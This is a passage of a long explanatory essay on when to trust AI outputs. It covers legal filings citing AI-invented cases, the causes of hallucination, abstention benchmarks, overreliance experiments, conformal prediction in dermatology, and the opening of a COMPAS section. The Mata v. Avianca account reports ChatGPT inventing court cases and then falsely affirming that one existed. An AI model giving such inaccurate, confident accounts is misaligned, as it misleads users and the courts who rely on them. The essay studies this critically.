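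The comparison does show that it would be unfair to demand perfect faithfulness only from models. Models are easier to hold to account in one respect, because a tester can give a model the same résumé many times with no memory of earlier tests, while a recruiter will recognise it the second time. But a hidden preference in a model can do more damage, because a widely used model applies it to every employer's applicants, while different recruiters' preferences may partly cancel out.

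### Explanations that do not reach the user

Even a faithful explanation gives a user no good reason to accept an answer if she cannot connect the explanation to anything she knows. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that an explanation can fail in this way even when the user and the explainer share enough knowledge for it to succeed. Their example is a doctor who wants to understand a diagnostic program that combines many decision trees. An engineer could compare the program to getting second opinions, which the doctor already understands, but may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

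They model an explanation as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, of which the user shares *K*, and all of the explainer's concepts are connected to the one that needs explaining. The explainer tries one concept at a time until reaching one that the user shares. The expected number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1).

With 300 concepts and 9 shared ones, an explanation takes 30 attempts on average. If nothing is shared, it cannot succeed at all.

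The user does not know *K*, and every failure is evidence that it is small. If she starts by treating every possible value as equally likely, her estimated chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt and 1/(*t* + 2) after *t* failures. Suppose she values understanding ten times as much as the effort of one attempt. After nine failures her estimated chance is 1/11, which is below 1/10, so she should give up. With 9 shared concepts out of 300, she will fail nine times and give up in about three cases out of four, even though an explanation exists and both sides are honest and willing.

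Truong and colleagues conclude that users will sometimes have to trust a system instead of understanding it, and recommend that developers build records of reliability that others can verify. They also warn that users may settle for a fluent but false explanation. Their model probably exaggerates the difficulty, because its explainer chooses concepts without knowing what the user already knows, whereas a user can tell a language model what she knows before it starts. She also doesn't have to choose between understanding the explanation and trusting the system, since she can ask someone with the missing knowledge to check the explanation for her.

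## Invented court citations and the missing "I don't know"

Checking a legal citation takes much less knowledge than checking an explanation, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing citations that AI systems invented. The best-known example comes from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca by Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what Mata's lawyers did.

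Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine".

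He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". The wording implied that such cases existed. A human assistant who found none would probably have told him so, but ChatGPT described cases that did not exist.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation has the correct form for a federal appeals court decision, and the text named real judges. But the text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switched to an Anish Varghese who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cited other cases that do not exist.

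Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had already searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial law databases.

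A calculation with invented numbers shows how little that reply was worth. Suppose Schwartz was 90 per cent sure that *Varghese* was real before he searched for it, and that such a search finds a real decision 95 per cent of the time. After the search failed, the probability that the case was real should have dropped to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.31.

If ChatGPT confirms 99 per cent of real cases but also 95 per cent of those it invented, its confirmation raises the probability that a case is real only slightly, to 0.32. The confirmation provides almost no evidence because ChatGPT gives it nearly as often for invented cases as for real ones.

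Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. But under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in law, which an invented opinion cannot provide. He ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

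Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could penalise the lawyers only for acting in bad faith, not for careless research. He found bad faith partly because they stood by the cases after both Avianca and the court had questioned them.

### More than 2,000 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The number had tripled by 10 October 2026. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports that the database then listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

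Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The count doesn't measure how many invented citations went unnoticed or what share of AI-assisted filings contain them, so the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer checking by courts.

Professionals still make this mistake too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during a web search. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT. A law database would not have exposed the invented testimony, which has to be checked against the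 trial record.

Courts have generally responded by insisting on checks, and some have made the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties can be much heavier than in Mata's case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

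Lawyers still need to check the answers that specialised tools give them. Many of these tools use retrieval, searching a collection of real documents before the model writes its answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer would need evidence of that before relying on them.

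### Why fluent models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Patterns such as spelling recur constantly, so the model learns them well. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen it can only produce a date that looks right.

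They show that such errors arise even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof compares producing true sentences with an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is true. Suppose there are *N* possible false sentences, and we use the model as a judge by accepting any sentence it would produce with a probability above 1/*N*. We test this judge on a mixture of half true sentences and half false ones, with every false one equally likely, so each false sentence makes up 1/(2*N*) of the test. Wrongly accepting one adds 1/(2*N*) to the judge's error rate, but the model produces that sentence with a probability above 1/*N*, which is more than twice as much.

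The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate, after correcting for true sentences that the judge rejects. When nothing in the data separates true from false, as with birthdays the data doesn't include, the judge must often be wrong, so the model must often make false statements.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

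A model can learn from thousands of examples how to write the volume, page, court and year in a legal citation. But what is printed on page 1339 of volume 925 is arbitrary, so the model can learn it only from a record of that particular case. It can therefore get the form exactly right while inventing the content. The rarity of such records may not fully explain why models invent citations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of the paper, notes that models often invent references to publications, even though real ones tend to appear in several places. It suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

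The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and a blank scores zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

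They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this in the instructions, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is greater than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is the acceptance threshold from the first section, applied to the system that answers instead of the user who decides whether to accept. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.)

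| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, a model should answer in all four rows. With the penalty, it should leave the first two blank, does equally well either way in the third, and should answer in the fourth.

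A legal brief might call for a much higher confidence threshold than a pub quiz, and the same model could meet both if the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer. But few users state one. A lawyer who asks for "more cases" has not told the system that an invented case is far worse than no case.

### How often models decline to answer

The 2026 paper reports how four of the most capable models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, such as when a certain Mexican general was vice president. The shares in the table are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published.

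| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy but moves up to second place if each wrong answer loses a point, because it made fewer errors than GPT-5 and Grok 4. It declined a third of the questions, but the answers it did give were still unreliable. Only about 55 per cent of them were right, hardly more than for those two models, because it answered many questions that it should have left blank.

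Telling the models about a penalty of one point improved all four scores, so they could adjust to the stakes to some extent. At a threshold of 75 per cent, however, every model scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The researchers also asked each model the same question twice and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

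Newer models have replaced all four, and these were hard questions, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday use. Models also differ widely in how they respond to questions that have no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify bacteria with made-up names and could reply "NA" for unfamiliar species. About a third of all replies gave a classification anyway. The rate was 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a small model, and 92 per cent for the worst model. A model evidently doesn't need to be large or have broad knowledge to decline a question, at least when the instructions offer that option.

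### What users do with a confident answer

A model may have usable information about its own uncertainty that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People usually overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their judgments were worse than the models' confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

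An AI model's answer can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline any of them. Some could also ask an AI model for help. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 3 per cent.

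The model's answers were almost always wrong. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants who had no money at stake got about 27 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9 per cent with it. In one of these experiments, they also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

The researchers expected money to make people more careful. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments. In the earlier one, participants chose whether to see the model's answer, and in the later one it appeared automatically.

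| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI automatic, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI automatic, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, participants with AI declined to answer a little more often and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than participants without AI. In the last row, people with AI answered 79 per cent of the questions wrong and 14 per cent right, and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without AI lost less than 1 cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

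Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly relying on a good adviser. But participants did not know that the advice was bad, and most had probably used chatbots that were often right. Someone with a reliable adviser should say "I don't know" less often, so the fall in declined answers is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. Because they chose the questions this way, the experiments also do not show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary life, or whether declined answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right. The researchers say that nobody has tested this.

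The fall in accuracy is more troubling. The number of right answers fell by two-thirds, so participants must also have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. If they had used the model only when they had no idea, its errors would have replaced blanks and wrong guesses, and the number of right answers would have stayed about the same. The researchers did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere, and a lawyer who risks a fine has a stronger reason to check than someone who risks 10 cents. But the experiment with automatic answers resembles a web search that displays an AI answer nobody asked for, like the one that apparently misled the English prosecutor.

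### Testimony or an instrument reading

How much a user should check a chatbot's claims depends partly on what kind of source it is. Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn by being told, which includes most of history and science. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. David Hume thought they also need evidence that such reports are usually true.

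One view is that a chatbot's statements are testimony, or close to it, because chatbots answer questions in ordinary sentences and users take the answers as claims about the world. A chatbot may have no beliefs, but that need not matter. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still learn from her, so Lackey concludes that the reliability of the statements matters, rather than the speaker's beliefs. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), calling machines' statements "quasi-testimony". One difference they found is that machines' statements, unlike people's, are scripted in advance for a particular context. Chatbots no longer work from such scripts, which makes the comparison with human speakers more natural.

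The other view is that a chatbot's output is only an instrument reading, like the number on a thermometer. Its defenders can draw on Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), which argues that a person who tells you something also gives you her assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. Castel could fine the lawyers and make them write letters, but he could not have held ChatGPT responsible in this way. OpenAI might be liable for some harms, but it had not assured anyone that *Varghese* was real.

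The two views imply different requirements for a new user. If chatbot statements are testimony and Reid is right, Schwartz was entitled to accept the first cases ChatGPT gave him until his search failed, which gave him a reason to doubt them and look further. If the statements are instrument readings, he was never entitled to accept them, because nobody relies on an unfamiliar instrument without some evidence that it works for the purpose. He would have needed to know how often ChatGPT's citations were correct, which he didn't. The instrument view also explains why it was pointless to ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, since he needed a reading from a different instrument.

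The instrument view is the better guide for users. Trusting people by default works reasonably well because someone who quotes a case by volume and page has usually seen it, and because people who make things up risk their reputations. A precise citation from a language model is much weaker evidence that the case exists, because the model has learned what precise citations look like. But a chatbot is also unlike a thermometer, because its reliability can vary greatly from one question to the next, so a good record on famous cases is weak evidence of reliability on obscure ones.

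For court filings, the choice between the two views matters less, because even a trusted human's word is not enough. LoDuca, who signed the filing, had read none of the cases. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and Castel still found that he had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry of his own. A low error rate would not replace checking either. If a tool gets 98 per cent of its citations right and its errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one that is false.

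Once a lawyer has read the decision itself, she no longer depends on the chatbot's word for what it says. But confirming that a case exists is only the first of four checks, and Mata's lawyers would have needed all of them:

1. **Does the source exist?** A search for *Varghese* would have failed, as Schwartz's did.
2. **Does it contain the quoted words?** The invented opinion quoted a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, but the words are not in it.
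3. **Does it support the claim?** Most of the real decisions that Mata's lawyers cited did not support the points they were making.
4. **Has the answer left something out?** ChatGPT had told Schwartz that the time limit depended on the law of the country where the case was filed. Courts have generally held that the Convention is meant to make such limits uniform.

A lawyer can do the first three checks quickly because they start from the citation, and Hicks describes free tools that help people without a paid database. The fourth takes longer because the chatbot's answer gives her nothing to look up. She has to search for contrary decisions herself, which is much of the work she may have hoped to avoid.

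## Systems that give a set of answers or decline to answer

A lawyer can look up a citation, but a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a program often has to act before anyone knows whether it is right. To diagnose skin cancer, for example, dermatologists photograph suspicious marks through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and researchers have trained many programs to classify the pictures. ISIC 2019, a public collection of these pictures, sorts them into eight diagnoses, including melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and ordinary moles. Melanomas and moles can look so alike that both doctors and programs confuse them.

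A program that must name one diagnosis for every photo of a skin lesion will sometimes call a melanoma a mole. If it were allowed to, it could instead decline to answer and leave the photo to a doctor, or list every plausible diagnosis.

### Too little data or an unclear picture

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself and does not shrink. A program trained on few pictures of dark skin may be unsure about a melanoma that a dermatologist would recognise at once. More training pictures would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by a blurred photograph.

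Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for unclear pictures. They trained five types of neural network on ISIC 2019 and found that all five got the same pictures wrong more often than chance could explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these pictures and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The researchers measured agreement with the true diagnosis using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The dermatologists scored 0.61 on the pictures the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 on the ones they had got wrong, so most of the difficulty probably lay in the pictures. Poor image quality explained part of that difficulty.

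Aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced using the picture alone, but a sharper photograph or a biopsy could still settle the diagnosis. Some medical questions have no such test. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flare-ups in multiple sclerosis, which partly depend on random factors. The type of uncertainty affects what a doctor should do next. An experienced colleague may recognise the mark if the program was trained on too few similar cases, but if the picture is unclear, the colleague will struggle too and the doctor needs new evidence.

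### Chow's rule for declining

The engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and declining cost *d*. If the likeliest diagnosis has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the program should decline when

*p* < 1 − *d*.

This is an acceptance threshold for a case in which declining has a price. If sending a patient to a dermatologist costs a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a program gives these probabilities for two pictures (the numbers are invented):

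| | Mole | Melanoma | All other diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Picture B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The program should decline to diagnose picture A and should call picture B a mole. Many chatbots seldom decline because the usual tests reward guessing, but a clinic can set its own threshold for declining, based on how much harm a wrong or withheld diagnosis would do there.

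The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and those from neural networks often are not. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) recommends using labelled cases to find a confidence level above which the program's answers reach a chosen accuracy. This can take a lot of data. On tissue slides, 10,000 labelled images allowed a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

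The simple form of the rule also treats all errors alike. If the system calls picture B a mole, there is a 10 per cent chance that it misses a melanoma, which is a much worse error than mistaking one harmless mark for another.

### Conformal prediction step by step

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated frequency. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common version that works with any classifier and needs only some labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on. With 99 of these calibration cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, it has three steps:

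1. **Score the calibration cases.** Each score is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had melanoma and the program gave melanoma 0.7, the score is 0.3.
2. **Find the cutoff.** Rank the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with *n* cases and an error rate of *α*, the cutoff is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.
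3. **Build the set for a new picture.** Score every diagnosis as if it were the true one, and include each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08. Pictures A and B therefore both get the set {mole, melanoma}. If patient A has melanoma, a program that gave only its most likely answer would miss it.

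The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. Add the new patient's score for her true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 calibration scores. If she is like the earlier patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. In symbols, for a new picture *X* with true diagnosis *Y* and prediction set *C*(*X*),

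P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. It holds even for a poor program, which gets the same coverage (the share of lists that contain the correct diagnosis) by producing longer lists, if necessary with all eight diagnoses.

Prediction sets can still help users decide what to do next. In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the set contained the true label in 79.7 per cent of cases where the program's first choice was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set showed that the tumour's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was unclear, so she needed another laboratory test. Sets that list many labels would also often include the true one, so the figure means little without the size of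 the sets.

### What the 90 per cent applies to

The 90 per cent is an average over both new patients and possible calibration samples. A hospital that calibrates its program once may draw an unlucky sample and keep using it for years. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a tissue classifier many times with different samples. With 10 images, 19 per cent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 per cent, and with 200 images the problem disappeared. In theory, the risk of coverage below 85 per cent with 99 cases is about 6 per cent.

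Coverage can also differ greatly between groups of patients. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a clinic where 95 per cent of patients are white and 5 per cent are black. If the sets contain the correct answer for 92 per cent of the white patients and 62 per cent of the black patients, overall coverage is still just over 90 per cent. In their experiment on skin images, coverage was above the target for moles and below it for melanoma, although the overall guarantee held.

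One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Lu, Lemay and colleagues did this for six skin types in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021). At an error rate of 10 per cent, differences in coverage between groups narrowed slightly, but differences in the length of the lists nearly tripled. Patients with the darkest skin, who made up about 4 per cent of the data, were among those who got longer lists. The longer lists reflect the program's uncertainty more accurately, but they are less useful to those patients.

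Even separate calibration does not guarantee 90 per cent coverage for a particular patient. Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data. A short list is not guaranteed to be reliable either. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a test with only two possible results, such as tumour or no tumour. A system could reach 90 per cent coverage on this test by listing both results for 90 per cent of patients and a single wrong result for the other 10 per cent, so that every definite answer was false. In practice, single answers are usually more accurate than average, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure this.

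Coverage can fall when a program moves to a new clinic, even if the pictures look the same. Suppose its sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95 per cent of moles and 70 per cent of melanomas. If a fifth of the patients have melanoma and the rest have moles, coverage is 90 per cent. At a specialist clinic where half have melanoma, it is 82.5 per cent. Differences in equipment can also lower coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a program on tissue slides from three clinics, and its coverage fell below the promised level on slides from two others. Recalibrating it with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. A hospital could do the same, but to notice the problem it would have to keep comparing the sets with confirmed diagnoses.

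### Experiments with people

A person given a set of answers still has to choose one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether prediction sets help people choose correctly. Their 450 participants identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to see the program's three most likely answers every time, or to see a conformal set whose length varied. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about as often as each other, and participants knew how often they did.

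In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people who always saw three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who always saw three. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Because they were also shorter on average, the experiment cannot fully separate the benefit of a shorter list from that of knowing when the program was unsure. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

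On two of the three tasks, the program's own first choice was still more accurate than people using the sets. On the emotion task, it was right 67 per cent of the time. The sets also made people less accurate on some objects that the program recognised poorly. None of the participants were experts doing their own jobs, so the results are only indirect evidence about doctors.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a larger study, in which 2,751 people classified pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Alone, they were right 76 per cent of the time, and the program was right 85 per cent. Some participants had to choose an answer from the set, while others could select "Other" and give a different answer. Across the useful range of error rates, those who had to stay within the set did better, probably because people who are free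 to reject advice often reject it in the wrong cases, as in the experiments on explanations.

When people must choose from the system's set, someone who would have been right alone will be wrong if the set omits the correct answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to limit how often this harm occurs, and find that doing so can reduce average accuracy. The case for forcing a choice is weaker in medicine than in a picture quiz, because a dermatologist may know that a mark has doubled in size in a month, which the program cannot detect from one photograph.

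### What a set does not tell a decision maker

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely. A doctor with a calibrated probability for each diagnosis could work out which action has the lowest expected loss. With only the set, she has no single best way to choose unless she uses other information or decides to guard against the worst case.

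Pictures A and B show the problem because the system gave the same set of diagnoses for both. In the table, the costs for melanoma come from *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), and the costs for a mole are invented. The last two columns ignore the other diagnoses and use a 40 per cent chance of melanoma for picture A and 10 per cent for picture B.

| Action | Cost if melanoma | Cost if mole | Worst case | Expected cost, picture A | Expected cost, picture B |
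|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine follow-up | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Referral to a dermatologist | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Urgent specialist care | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

If the probabilities are right, a biopsy is best for patient A and routine follow-up is best for patient B. A doctor who sees only the set cannot tell the two patients apart. If she chooses the action with the best worst case, she will biopsy both. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this rule is optimal for a cautious decision maker who knows only the set and its coverage. The rule will seem too cautious to a doctor who wants the best average result, because it gives an unlikely melanoma as much weight as a probable one.

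Showing the probabilities beside the set would help if they were calibrated, but estimating reliable probabilities for many diagnoses takes far more data than setting a conformal cutoff. Doctors may not want them either. One radiologist told Lu and colleagues in an interview, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." A set is most useful as a shortlist for a doctor who can gather more evidence, and is a poor basis for choosing between actions that could do very different amounts of harm.

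### From an honest list to a safe action

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that prediction sets have had limited practical impact because predictions are almost never the end goal. Even when a set of possible diagnoses includes melanoma, the patient may still end up in routine follow-up. Acting safely also requires deciding when to hand a case to a person, which steps need permission, and which kinds of failure are tolerable.

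Li and Yu's method chooses a set of possible diagnoses and an action together, and adds a penalty when a serious disease is likely and the action would be harmful. For one melanoma in the ISIC 2019 dataset, it gave the set {melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma} and recommended urgent specialist care. The doctor would not have to decide between the two cancers before acting, since both need urgent attention.

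With the penalty, the share of patients with either cancer whom the program assigned to routine follow-up fell from 1.84 to 0.66 per cent on average. Another version of the older method, with different coverage, made even fewer of these errors. On chest X-rays, serious errors fell from 4.68 to 0.54 per cent, but the average cost per patient tripled, according to cost figures the researchers set with clinicians' help. If those figures are right, the extra caution adds more cost than it removes. But nobody has validated them, and a limit on serious errors offers some protection if they are wrong. All these results come from old images, so they do not show what would happen to patients.

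The method also rules out claims that the data cannot support. The safety test included only 42 patients with squamous cell carcinoma. The program made no serious errors on them, but Li and Yu did not certify that its error rate for this cancer was below 5 per cent. Testing one version of the program would have required at least 59 cases without an error, and they needed 199 because they were testing many versions at once.

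Deferring to a person is safe only if it is selective. When Li and Yu added a referral option to the chest X-ray task and set the penalty for referring low enough, the program referred every patient. A hospital using it would gain nothing, and its specialists would have less time for the patients who need them most.

The case for asking first is strongest when a step cannot be undone. Lu and colleagues give the example of stroke, which doctors often treat with a drug that dissolves clots. The drug makes a stroke caused by bleeding worse, so doctors first order a brain scan to rule out bleeding. A program that put the chance of bleeding at 5 per cent could be perfectly calibrated and still be dangerous if it then ordered the drug. A safe system would ask a doctor to rule out bleeding first.

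An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, faces such choices repeatedly. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a way for an agent and a person to share these choices in a game about fighting wildfires. At each step, the agent scored the possible actions, and the system let the player choose only from those that scored close to the best. Among 1,600 participants, people with this help did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone and over 2 per cent better than the agent by itself.

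When several actions had similar scores, the agent let the player choose among them. But when one action scored far above the rest, the player was offered only that one, even if the agent was wrong. The number of actions offered depended on the gap between scores, not on whether a mistake could be corrected. An agent that treated stroke patients by the same rule could give the drug without asking anyone whenever that option scored far enough above the others.

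## The COMPAS recidivism score and the values inside an error rate

A clinic that sets a threshold for referral decides how many missed cancers it will risk in order to spare other patients a needless appointment. American judges have used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), made a similar decision in advance.

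### What the score predicts

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on the use of COMPAS in sentencing, describes how the program works. It combines a defendant's criminal file with answers from an interview. Its report shows three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently. A separate part covers needs such as housing and treatment for addiction. When researchers wrote in 2018 that the risk score used 137 inputs, COMPAS's developer, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern needs and do not affect the risk score.

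ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to the company's guide, the general score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". The score ranks a defendant against a comparison group and is not a probability, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

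ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that courts have used scores of this kind at every stage of a criminal case, starting with bail. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin judges saw the scores in the reports they received before sentencing.

### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

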